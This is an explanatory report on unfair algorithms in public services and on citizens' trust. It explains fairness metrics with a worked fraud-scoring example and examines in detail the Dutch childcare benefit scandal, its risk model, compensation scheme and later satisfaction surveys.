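# Unfair algorithms in public services and what they do to citizens' trust

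## Basic terms: algorithms in public services, unfairness and trust

Government agencies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, how many hours of home care a disabled person gets, what grade a pupil leaves school with, who comes first for housing or a donated organ, and whose claim an official checks for fraud. Here, an algorithm is a fixed set of computed steps that makes or shapes an official decision. It can be a short formula or a computer model fitted to years of past cases. Some of these systems have treated people unevenly, and a few of the disputes grew into national scandals. The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents over childcare benefit, and Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income. Inquiries and courts have established a good deal about what went wrong inside the agencies, but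 the scandals' effect on citizens' trust is harder to measure.

### Four jobs

Public agencies use algorithms mainly to apply eligibility rules, match data, score risk, and rank people for services that cannot go to everyone.

Computers can apply eligibility rules well when the law states them exactly. In Catalonia, a 2015 law obliges energy companies to maintain a minimum supply to households that cannot pay and that meet certain conditions, such as low income. By one estimate, more than half of eligible households used to miss out because the procedure was too complicated. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes a program that a public consortium built to check the conditions. Each month the energy company sends the municipality a list of customers in arrears, and a civil servant uploads it. The program then collects each household's income and circumstances from other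 authorities' databases, tests them against the rules and fills in a report for the company. The same inputs always produce the same answer, so a household that disagrees can, in principle, go through the steps and find any mistake.

Data matching means comparing records that different agencies hold and treating differences as possible errors or fraud. Problems arise when one of the records is out of date or measures something else. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) gives the example of Serbia's Social Card registry, which began in 2022 and excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people from support, disproportionately Roma and people with disabilities. The registry still listed cars that their owners had long since sold for scrap, and it counted a donation for a funeral as income. Its design also left social workers less scope to check people's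 circumstances through home visits. Data matching does not have to cause such harm. South Korea's health insurer, which Frota also mentions, uses more than 30 linked databases to set people's contributions.

A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent, and agencies use it to choose whom to check. Zajko, in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, observes that simple rules suit eligibility screening, while machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules from past data, attracts agencies looking for fraud because it is good at finding hidden patterns. A claim gets a high score when it resembles earlier claims that turned out to be wrong. If those earlier cases were a skewed sample, the system may reproduce the skew, which the OECD (2025) lists among the main risks in *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries*.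 A Dutch system called SyRI drew on up to 17 government databases to score residents of low-income neighbourhoods without telling them. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights because it was opaque and concentrated on poor areas.

Prioritisation means ranking eligible people for a service that cannot go to all of them. In employment offices, a model estimates from jobseekers' work history and education who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time, and the office directs training or counselling to those people early. *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021) calls this profiling and distinguishes it from targeting (choosing a programme likely to help) and from matching people to vacancies. A high score here brings early support, whereas in fraud scoring it brings an investigation. Harm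 is also easier to miss in prioritisation, since people who drop down a list seldom learn by how much or why.

Agencies can use different kinds of algorithm for most of these jobs, and the kind they use affects how people can challenge a decision. Frota separates formulas written into law, statistical formulas that a person can still read, and machine-learned models whose logic exists only as numerical weights. A claimant can check a legal formula against the statute. They can also challenge a statistical formula if the agency publishes it, but Colombia kept confidential the income parameters of Sisbén, its system for selecting households for social programmes. A machine-learned model may contain no readable rule to dispute, so critics have to rely on error rates and audits of the training data.

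### Unfair outcomes and unfair procedures

Distributive fairness is about outcomes, specifically whether benefits and burdens fall fairly on people and groups. Procedural fairness is about how people are treated, which depends on whether they learn the reasons for a decision, get a hearing, are treated with respect and can appeal.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a fraud-scoring system on 100,000 recipients, 80,000 in group A and 20,000 in group B. In each group, 2% of claims are wrong, and the system flags 60% of those. It also flags 3% of the correct claims in group A and 9% in group B.

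| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong claims | 1,600 | 400 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 960 | 240 |
| Correct claims | 78,400 | 19,600 |
| Correct claims flagged | 2,352 | 1,764 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 12% |

A false positive is a person with a correct claim whom the system flags as suspect. Group A has more false positives, but only because it is four times as large as group B. A person with a correct claim is three times as likely to be flagged in group B, which makes up a fifth of the recipients but 43% of the false positives. A flag is also much weaker evidence of an incorrect claim in group B, where officials will find nothing wrong in about seven of every eight flagged files.

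The agency could still defend itself by truthfully saying that the system catches the same share of wrong claims in both groups. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) lists several standards that researchers apply to such systems: statistical parity (the same share of each group flagged), equal false positives, equal false negatives and equal predictive accuracy. The invented system meets only the standard of equal false negatives, because it misses 40% of wrong claims in both groups. It fails statistical parity because it flags about 4% of group A and 10% of group B.

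A better system could meet every standard here, because the two groups make mistakes equally often. The whole gap arises because the system is worse at recognising correct claims from group B. Suppose instead that 6% of the claims in group B were wrong, and that the system had identical error rates in both groups, flagging 60% of wrong claims and 3% of correct ones. Then 56% of the flagged claims in B would actually be wrong, against 29% in A, and the system would flag 6.4% of all claims in B against 4.1% in A. When groups really differ in how often their claims are wrong, an imperfect system cannot meet all the standards at once, and somebody has to choose which inequality to accept.

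These figures don't cover what happens after people are flagged. One agency might have an official phone all 5,316 of them, explain which record looked odd and keep paying until the matter is settled. Another might stop payment, give no reason and begin recovery, which means demanding that people repay benefits they have already received. Both agencies flag the same people, but the second also commits a procedural wrong. Stopping payment makes the distributive wrong worse too, because 4,116 people with correct claims lose income.

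### Perceived legitimacy and trust

Explanations of why procedure matters usually start with the work of Tom Tyler, an American psychologist who studies why people obey the law. In *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, Tyler (2006) defines legitimacy as a property of an authority or institution that leads people to believe it is proper and just, and so to feel they ought to defer to its decisions. Perceived legitimacy is citizens' belief that an institution has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. People can hold this belief even when they lose a case and dislike the result.

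Tyler argues that fair procedure produces much of people's trust in authorities. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide procedural justice into how an authority decides and how it treats people. Fair deciding involves voice (a chance to give one's side beforehand) and neutrality (consistent rules, applied to the facts without prejudice). Fair treatment involves respect and trust, here meaning a belief that the decision-maker means well and takes one's concerns seriously. In one study they cite, about 30% of people who called the police for help said that the problem went unsolved, yet callers judged the police mainly by how they had handled the request. Algorithms can affect neutrality and respect in opposite ways. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that people may see a computer as free of personal bias and also feel that being processed as a data point is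 an affront to their dignity.

Much of the evidence consists of correlations within surveys, where a person who is well disposed to the state may answer every question favourably. *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, a review of research on policing, finds encouraging signs that community policing with elements of procedural justice improves citizens' views of the police, but is cautious about whether fair treatment by police reduces crime. Courteous treatment also raises a moral problem, because it can make people accept a wrong decision. This is one reason why MacCoun (2005), *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, has the subtitle "The Double-Edged Sword of Procedural Fairness".

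Surveys measure procedural justice by asking people to grade an encounter. For his Chicago study, Tyler interviewed 1,575 residents and held a second round of interviews with 804 people a year later. He asked those whom the police had stopped whether the procedures were very fair, somewhat fair, somewhat unfair or very unfair. Graded answers matter for sensitive subjects. In the first round, all 1,575 people answered "never" when asked about taking inexpensive items from shops without paying, so the researchers added finer steps at that end of the scale for the second round.

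Surveys measure legitimacy by asking people whether an authority has the right to decide. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) uses a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries, which asked whether "the tax department always has the right to make people pay taxes", with matching statements for the police and the courts. The paper estimates that acceptance was about 17 percentage points higher among people with the best view of the state's competence (honest officials, laws enforced) than among those with the worst, and about 8 points higher among people who saw their treatment as fair rather than unfair. Competence was therefore more strongly associated with acceptance than fairness was in these data, but the study did not measure whether people complied.

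Trust in an agency is the expectation that one named body will act competently, honestly and with care. Scholars disagree about how it relates to legitimacy. Tyler and Mentovich treat trust and confidence as a component of legitimacy, while Levi and colleagues treat a trustworthy government as one of its causes. Separating trust from legitimacy is more useful for studying scandals, because a person may expect the benefits office to make mistakes and still accept its right to set the rules. Trust in an agency also differs from trust in government or in politicians, and survey evidence on it is limited. In the European Social Survey, a large cross-national study, people rate their trust in parliament, the police and politicians from 0 to 10, but the standard list includes no benefits agency. The OECD's 2024 survey in 27 countries came closer to the subject. In it, 40% of respondents thought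 government use of AI in processing applications was good for users, and 32% trusted the government with data it collects through digital tools and AI, while 37% did not. These answers reflect general attitudes to technology, so they cannot show whether trust in a particular agency has fallen.

### Evidence that a scandal changed trust

Trust changes for many reasons, so low trust after a scandal does not prove that the scandal lowered it. To study the effect, researchers use people's own reports, series of surveys from before and after the scandal, comparisons of affected and unaffected people, and survey experiments.

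Asking people directly whether an event changed their views is easy but often misleading. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the candidate Roy Moore, and 29% answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters meant they supported him anyway, because people often use a question about change to state their level of support. When some respondents could state that level first, the exaggeration shrank substantially. In 20 comparisons with randomised experiments, such questions got the direction of the effect wrong 12 times, a count that the later *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* leave unchanged. An alternative format, which asks for people's present view and then for the view they would hold had they never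 heard the news, got it wrong 3 times. A pollster who asks whether a benefits scandal has reduced trust in government faces the same problem, since people who never trusted the government are likely to say yes. Interviews with victims are still useful because they can show what hurt them, such as a false debt or a phone line that nobody answered.

Surveys taken before and after an event do not depend on people's memories. In the neatest version, a scandal happens to break during fieldwork, so researchers can compare people interviewed before it with those interviewed after. Ares and Hernández (2017), in *The corrosive effect of corruption on trust in politicians*, did this with the Bárcenas affair, a Spanish corruption scandal that broke during fieldwork for the European Social Survey, and could test whether its effect wore off. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during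 Surveys Design*, explain that the method assumes that nothing else important happens at the same time and that people interviewed late resemble those interviewed early. The second assumption fails if interviewers work through the country area by area. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, add that errors can also arise if people react before the event or if the event changes how candidly they answer. Interviewing the same people twice keeps the sample constant, but some may repeat their first answers.

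Algorithm scandals fit this design badly. Lawyers, journalists and inquiries brought out the facts of the Dutch affair and Robodebt over years, not on a single day. A long series of surveys can span that time and show whether trust recovers. But the longer the series runs, the more elections, price rises and changes of government it covers, and the harder it becomes to tell whether the scandal caused a fall in trust.

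Comparing affected with unaffected people helps to remove the effect of changes that happened to everyone. *A scandal effect?* compares Belgian municipalities that had a scandal before the 2018 local elections with municipalities that had none, and finds a scandal effect on voters' trust in local government and the mayor. An invented example shows two weaknesses of applying this method to benefits. Trust among people whom an agency wrongly accused falls from 5 to 3 on a ten-point scale, while trust among everyone else falls from 6 to 5 because they saw the news. A survey taken only afterwards would show a gap of 2 points, 1 of which existed before the accusations. Subtracting one group's fall from the other's gives 1 point, which is the extra harm of being accused but leaves out the 1 point that everyone lost.

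Such comparisons can also track people's views over time. *Trust no more?* (Solé Ollé and Sorribas, 2018) found that after corruption scandals in Spanish local government, perceptions of corruption gradually returned to their earlier level, but the loss of trust lasted longer, which the paper links to side effects of corruption such as fragmented local governments and strained budgets. It is uncertain whether a faulty fraud score would reduce trust for as long. Citizens may find a bad calculation easier to forgive than officials enriching themselves, or harder if the calculation was aimed at them.

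Survey experiments test cause and effect by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of a case and comparing their answers, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described decisions in policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, and varied how much a computer contributed. Respondents rated a procedure fairest when an official always made a separate analysis alongside the computer's prediction, and least fair when the computer decided alone. These ratings measure how fair a described procedure seemed to people who had no claim at stake and no history with the office in question. Some respondents in such studies have also already read about a real scandal, which can weaken the effect of what the researchers show them, and researchers cannot tell from a single questionnaire whether a changed opinion would last.

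## The Netherlands: fraud checks on childcare benefit

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, families lost savings and homes because officials stopped payments on thin suspicion and reclaimed whole years of benefit over small mistakes. The highest administrative court allowed this until 2019. People often describe the scandal as the story of a racist algorithm. The tax authority did use a computer model to choose which applications to check, and the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, but a check alone would not have ruined these families.

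### Paying first, checking later

Childcare benefit covers part of what working parents pay for day care or a childminder. The amount depends mainly on income and hours of care, which parents can only estimate in advance. The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, which was part of the tax authority during the scandal, pays advances based on those estimates. According to its annual report, *Jaarrapportage 2025*, parents get twelve monthly advances and then a final award, which can bring an extra payment or a demand for money back. The agency advanced about €5.1 billion for childcare for 2025.

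Repayment is a normal part of a system that pays benefits in advance. A parent might get a pay rise in March, or take a child out of day care in September, forget to report it and owe money the next year. In 2025, 6.5% of the agency's final awards across its four benefits led to a repayment of more than €500, even after campaigns and an app meant to prevent this. A gap between the advance and the final amount is therefore poor evidence of fraud.

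### Scoring the applications

In 2013 the tax authority began to score applications with a risk classification model. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International classed the model as a self-learning algorithm, meaning that it adjusts itself to new examples without a programmer writing each change. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores but got no explanation of the scores.

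One input to the tax authority's risk model was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported Amnesty's conclusion that people without it got higher scores. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, which enforces privacy law, had already found three violations: the tax authority had used citizenship in the risk model, it had used nationality to look for organised fraud, and in 2018 it still held the second nationalities of about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years before. The data protection authority called these practices unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A further fine of €3.7 million followed in April 2022, for a blacklist of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters.

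Accounts of the scandal often conflate citizenship and dual nationality. If the model's input was Dutch citizenship, the model would have counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. The tax office has admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, but that scrutiny may not have come from the model.

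A self-learning model can pick up a link between citizenship and risk from officials' past choices about which files to check. Suppose that 5% of applications from both citizens and non-citizens contain a mistake, but that officials have checked 30% of non-citizens' files and 10% of citizens' files. They will have found mistakes in 1.5% of all non-citizens' files and 0.5% of all citizens'. If the training data count every unchecked file as correct, the model will rate non-citizens as three times as risky. Real differences can also produce a link, for instance if people who read little Dutch make more errors on the forms. In both cases, applicants get a higher score because of their citizenship rather than anything they have done.

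### Suspecting all of an agency's customers

Many parents came under suspicion without being flagged by the model. In 2013 the Dutch press reported that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to register as residents and claim benefits. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the press had exaggerated a more nuanced reality, and that the furore helped push the tax office to treat non-Dutch claimants more aggressively.

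Around that time the tax authority set up a team to pursue "facilitators", organisations it suspected of helping people claim wrongly. Some of these were agencies that matched parents with childminders. When the team suspected an agency, the tax authority could stop benefit payments to its customers as a group, and each parent then had to prove they were entitled to the money. In the best-known investigation, which started in 2014, it stopped payments to about 300 parents who used one agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, examined the treatment of 232 of these families and in 2017 judged it disproportionately harsh.

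The government has since had to define biased treatment in order to compensate people for it. It looks for five signs in how officials handled a file once they had it, which the state secretary responsible for the compensation scheme listed in a letter to parliament on 3 July (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). Officials may have stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case, demanded too wide a range of documents, run a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for missing information, or refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

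### Repaying everything

Parents had to show that they had paid the full cost of their childcare, including the share that the benefit did not cover. For years, the tax authority treated parents who fell short by any amount as having no right to the benefit. For example, a parent might have childcare costs of €12,000 a year, receive €10,000 in benefit and have receipts for only €1,700 of the remaining €2,000. Under a proportional rule, the parent would keep 97.5% of the benefit, because 97.5% of the cost had been paid, and would repay €250. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owed the full €10,000, or €30,000 after making the same mistake three years in a row.

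Some parents could not get affordable instalments to pay off a debt of that size. The authority had labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence (in Dutch, *opzet/grove schuld*), often without looking closely at each case. The label barred a parent from a personal payment plan, which sets the instalments at what the household can spare. The standard plan runs for 24 months, so a debt of €30,000 would cost €1,250 a month. Few families on childcare benefit could afford that, and if they did not pay, the authority could recover the money from their wages or other benefits.

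For a long time, going to court did parents little good. The 2024 inquiry found that the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing approach even after its disastrous effects had become known. The court held that the statute left the authority no choice. In October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to what a parent had paid, and could reduce a repayment demand that was too harsh. Parliament had not changed the relevant rules in between, so the severity had come partly from how officials and judges read the law. The court apologised to parents in 2021.

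Dutch News reports that, according to the inquiry, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Some of those families would have come to the attention of child protection anyway, so the count does not show how many children would have stayed at home without the debts.

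### The model's share of the blame

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes racial profiling as part of the system's design and attributes to it the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents, mostly from low-income families. There is a sound argument for giving the model this central role, because it helped decide which files officials examined. If it sent them non-citizens' files more often, non-citizens also ran a higher risk of facing the all-or-nothing rule, the label and the courts, even if everyone treated them fairly from then on. Officials who could not see why a file had scored high were also unlikely to notice that citizenship was part of the reason.

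But the model cannot explain all of those accusations, because the wrongful recoveries go back to 2004 and the model started in 2013. The families in Eindhoven came under suspicion because of the agency they used. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the affair in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of answers to common questions.

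Two parliamentary investigations also put most of the blame on people and institutions. The 2020 committee questioned ministers and senior officials in public and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), that December. It concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law in running the childcare benefit. It blamed the tax authority for treating parents as a group, and ministers for failing to act on what they knew. Parliament had passed a law with no hardship clause, and the administrative courts had upheld a harsh reading of it.

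The 2024 inquiry, led by the Socialist MP Michiel van Nispen, looked at fraud policy more widely. It found that several government services had recorded nationality as a risk factor, which broke equal treatment rules. It concluded that MPs and journalists had encouraged each other to demand tougher policy. The committee described those in power as "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights", and warned that the patterns behind the scandal were still there.

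Imagining one change at a time helps separate the model's effect from the rest. If the tax authority had replaced the model with a lottery, officials would still have stopped payments and reclaimed everything over small errors. Roughly as many families would have suffered, perhaps somewhat fewer if the model was any good at finding mistakes, and fewer of them would have been non-citizens. If the tax authority had kept the biased model but reclaimed money in proportion to the errors, non-citizens would still have faced more checks and more demands for paperwork. That would have been discrimination, and the data protection authority would have had the same grounds to object, but the parent in the example above would have owed €250. By this comparison, the law, the officials and the courts explain most of the severity, while the model explains part of its uneven distribution.

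It is hard to say how large a part the model played. The compensation scheme has looked at almost 70,000 cases, but officials recognise victims by how the authority treated them, whether or not the model flagged them. The scheme's totals therefore cannot show how many victims the model selected.

Amnesty calls for a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them to score people for fraud, as Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva explain in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. A proxy is a seemingly neutral feature, such as a postcode, that correlates with a protected one. Proxies are harder to ban than nationality, as the agency's present method shows. Parents must work, study or follow a similar programme to qualify, and the agency confirms this automatically where it can. Where it has no data, officials check a selection of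 applications by hand. In another letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) of 6 July, a different state secretary, who oversees the benefits agency, assured MPs that a link abroad is not in itself a factor in this selection. But she or he acknowledged in the same letter that automatic confirmation succeeds less often for applicants with such a link. A neutral rule can therefore still send more of them to manual review, a problem Amsterdam also faced when it tried to build a fair fraud model.

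### Resignation and compensation

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after the committee published its findings. Journalists and a few persistent MPs had spent years getting the facts out. The resignation was a public admission of responsibility, but its effect was limited because an election was already due in March. Rutte's party won it, and he went on to lead the next cabinet.

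The government had by then promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, in a scheme known as the Catshuisregeling after the prime minister's official residence. A quick first check decides who gets that sum early. In a fuller assessment afterwards, a case handler goes through the records year by year and writes down the parent's own account. Compensation includes 25% of the amount the parent wrongly lost, for material damage, and €500 for every half-year the trouble lasted, for distress. A parent who lost €20,000 and spent ten years in difficulty would get €5,000 for material damage and €10,000 for distress.

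Parents could apply until the end of 2023. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry's progress report, gives these totals:

| Position at 31 December 2025 | Parents |
|---|---|
| Applied | 69,577 |
| Assessment finished | 69,218 |
| Recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Paid at least €30,000 | 43,301 |
| Granted more than €90,000 | 1,864 |

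The average award was €40,418, and about 60% of recognised parents got no more than the minimum. The assessments are almost complete, so these totals should change only slowly. They can still rise, because about 2,500 of the parents' objections concerned whether they were victims at all.

The first check was unreliable. About a third of the parents whom the scheme eventually recognised had failed it and qualified only at the full assessment. The scheme was also slow. The government had demanded papers from parents on short notice, but it now missed its own deadlines. According to the government's answers to MPs in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, judges had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it had missed that date in 14,083 cases. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded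 that penalty payments no longer gave the office an incentive to decide on time.

By the end of 2025 the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion. Only about €1.7 billion of that was the compensation counted above. Much of the rest was spent on debt relief, extra damages, support from municipalities and running the scheme.

Some of the money may also have gone to people whom the tax authority had not wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains how this could have happened. Officials recognised many parents as victims because the tax authority seemed to have stopped their benefit without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. But a record of those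 letters showed that many of these parents had received one, and the Government Audit Service confirmed earlier in 2026 that the record was accurate. According to NRC's sources, senior officials and politicians had blocked use of the record because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again.

Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for the compensation scheme, rejects this account as incorrect and incomplete. Palmen had been a lawyer at the tax authority, and in 2017 she warned in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly towards the parents in the Eindhoven case. In the July letter on compensation she argued that the record shows only that the authority sent a standard letter, not how a parent responded or what else officials did. A parent might also qualify on several grounds. The government would have to repeat every assessment to find out who should not have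 qualified, and Palmen refuses to do that because parents were promised they would not have to pay the money back. Her argument explains why nobody can derive an exact number of wrong payments from the letters, but doubt remains about parents whose main ground was a missing letter that turns out to exist. The total of 43,753 is best read as the number of people who qualified under deliberately generous rules, and the number whom the authority wronged could be a good deal lower.

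Parents whose losses went beyond the standard award can claim extra damages. More than 20,000 had done so by 1 June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000 in all. They can choose between MijnHerstel, the ministry's online desk, and SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month and SGH takes about three times as long, yet four out of five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Parents may distrust the ministry, or they may prefer to tell their story to a person, and we can't tell which from this figure alone. SGH closes about 300 cases a month and would need to close at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. At its present pace it would close about 4,500 by then, but it had some 7,250 open in July. Some parents wait 180 days before SGH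 takes up their claim, a delay Moinat (2026) complained about to the government in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*.

The benefits agency paused debt collection for about 100,000 people during the assessments, and by July 2026 it had lifted the pause for about 71,000. It has forgiven debts from the scandal up to 2020 but collects newer ones. It also still pays benefits in advance. The state secretary responsible for the agency told parliament that there are still many high repayments and that the system needs reform, but that a large reform will not come soon. The ministry had hoped to let people take only 80% of their advance to lower their risk of owing money. In a laboratory experiment with an adjustable advance, about 68% of participants used the option. The ministry has shelved the plan because of technical limits and other priorities.

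The main unfinished part of the compensation now concerns the families' children. In September 2026 the government decided, at least for now, not to review the files of all the children whom the authorities had removed from home, although it had promised to. Parents and children reacted angrily (EenVandaag, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). On 25 November the district court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm that the children of one affected parent had suffered (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). The ruling concerns only that family, but other children may try to rely on it. On 3 December three MPs put questions about it to the government (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

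## Dutch trust in the benefits agency and the state after the scandal

The polling firm I&O Research surveyed 1,448 Dutch adults for the newspaper NRC on 1 and 2 March 2021, six weeks after the cabinet resigned (Kanne and Driessen, 2021, *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties*). Of the respondents, 71% said they had lost trust in government because of the childcare benefit scandal, 51% because of the damage from gas extraction in the province of Groningen, and 36% because of the handling of the pandemic.

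Those percentages may not measure change accurately, because people often answer a question about change by giving their general opinion. Supporters of Forum voor Democratie, a radical-right party whose voters trusted the government far less than average, probably did so here. Nearly all of them said the scandal had lowered their trust, and almost nine in ten said the same of the gas damage and of the pandemic. Yet only 10% of them chose the scandal as the affair for which they blamed the government most.

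Voters of the governing parties answered differently. About half of the supporters of Rutte's party, the VVD, said the scandal had lowered their trust, while only 8% said the same of the pandemic. Among supporters of D66, one of its coalition partners, the figures were about 80% and 28%. These voters had little reason to criticise the government, and they distinguished sharply between the two affairs. The scandal therefore probably lowered trust in the government somewhat, though fewer than 71% of people may really have changed their view.

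Almost all respondents had heard of the case, but only 54% said they knew what it was about, so at least 17% of the sample reported losing trust over an affair whose details they did not know. The short text that I&O Research showed them mentioned the tax authority and its fraud checks, but no computer model. Amnesty's report on the model came out later that year. The poll therefore cannot separate any reaction to an algorithm from the reaction to the whole affair.

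When explaining their answers in their own words, many respondents described the scandal as a structural fault in a state that distrusts its citizens and discriminates between them. They tended to see the gas damage as a case where everything that could go wrong did. Of those who had heard of the scandal, 47% thought the cabinet's resignation was not enough. When I&O Research asked this group what else should happen, the most common answer was that the government should become more humane (59%).

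The same poll measured how much people trusted various institutions at that moment. Trust in ministers was 49%, up from 45% in February 2018, and trust in members of parliament had risen from 43% to 49%. A majority of 53% trusted the government as a whole, but I&O Research had not asked that question in this form before. The scandal may have kept trust from rising further. Trust may also have risen early in the pandemic and then dropped when the scandal came to a head, but two polls three years apart cannot show whether this happened.

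### Marks out of ten

Yearly surveys give more detail on the timing. Since 2010 the benefits agency has asked benefit recipients to rate its general performance out of 10. It asks the same question of intermediaries, professionals such as social workers, landlords, childcare organisations and municipal staff who help people with their benefits. Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025) covers 873 recipients and 381 intermediaries. The tax authority (Belastingdienst) asks taxpayers to rate its performance in a separate survey, the *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025).

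| Year | Benefits agency: recipients | Benefits agency: intermediaries | Tax authority: private taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.64 | 6.80 | 6.60 |
| 2020 | 6.50 | 6.41 | 6.45 |
| 2021 | 6.03 | 6.51 | 6.08 |
| 2022 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 6.12 |
| 2023 | 6.05 | 6.55 | 5.92 |
| 2024 | 6.74 | 7.09 | 6.24 |
| 2025 | 6.93 | 7.05 | 6.44 |

Recipients' average mark fell by 0.61 between 2019 and 2021, and the share who gave a fail (5 or lower) rose from 17% to 31%. Most of the drop in the average came between the 2020 and 2021 surveys. The agency now surveys recipients in early summer, and if it also did so in 2020, the parliamentary committee's report and the cabinet's resignation both came between those two surveys. The average mark stayed low until 2023, then rose to 6.93 in 2025, the highest since the series began, when 16% of recipients gave a fail.

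The agency's combined mark, which counts recipients and intermediaries equally, had fallen by about as much before the affair became a national scandal. It went from 6.48 in 2013 to 6.01 in 2015, compared with a fall from 6.72 to 6.27 between 2019 and 2021. Most of the earlier drop came from intermediaries, whose mark fell by 0.74 between 2013 and 2014. They may have noticed the harder line on fraud years before the newspapers did, but ordinary trouble with payments or forms could have had the same effect, and the survey does not record their reasons. Recipients' mark fell by 0.37 between 2013 and 2015, clearly less than between 2019 and 2021, so the later fall was unusual for recipients but not for the agency as a whole.

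### Testing the recovery

The agency changed its survey several times during the recovery. Until 2023 the question named "Belastingdienst-Toeslagen", the benefits branch of the tax authority. From 2024 it named only "Dienst Toeslagen", and the mark recipients gave rose by 0.69 that year. Some may have given a higher mark because the question no longer mentioned the tax authority.

Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2024* (2024) reports that the agency also switched to a different panel of respondents in 2023. That year's sample had a larger share of highly educated people than before, and probably a larger share than among recipients in general. The imbalance was gone in 2024. If highly educated people rate the agency lower, the sample accounts for part of the 2023 low and part of the rise that followed.

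Neither change can explain the whole recovery. Intermediaries do not come from the panel, since the agency supplies their contact details, yet their mark rose by 0.54 between 2023 and 2024, though they did see the new name in the question. The tax authority kept its name throughout, and private taxpayers' mark for it rose by 0.52 between 2023 and 2025. Satisfaction with the tax telephone line, which also handles calls about benefits, rose among recipients who had used it, from 2.79 out of 5 in 2023 to 3.64 in 2025. Only about a tenth of recipients had called, so that last figure is based on roughly a hundred people.

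Recipients' mark for the benefits agency rose by 0.88 between 2023 and 2025, 0.36 more than the rise in taxpayers' mark for the tax authority. If this extra rise came entirely from the new name and the change in the sample, a rough correction puts recipients' mark at about 6.57 in 2025, close to the 6.64 of 2019. On this cautious reading, recipients' opinion took about four years to return to its earlier level. The extra rise may instead reflect better service, in which case the record mark is real.

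Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, has reported a trust score only since 2021, after the scandal broke, so the score cannot show how the scandal changed trust. It averages recipients' answers to nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The score was 3.14 in 2021, 3.16 in 2022 and 3.06 in 2023, then 3.51 in 2024 and 3.58 in 2025. The agency reworded the statements in 2024, the year the score jumped. For example, "does its best to help when someone needs help" became "does its best to help me when I need help". Someone who has read about the scandal but had no trouble with their own benefit can easily be more positive about the second statement. The survey's score for how adequately the agency treats people also rose, from 2.78 to 3.89, when its statements changed that year. The agency itself warns against comparing scores from before and after the change.

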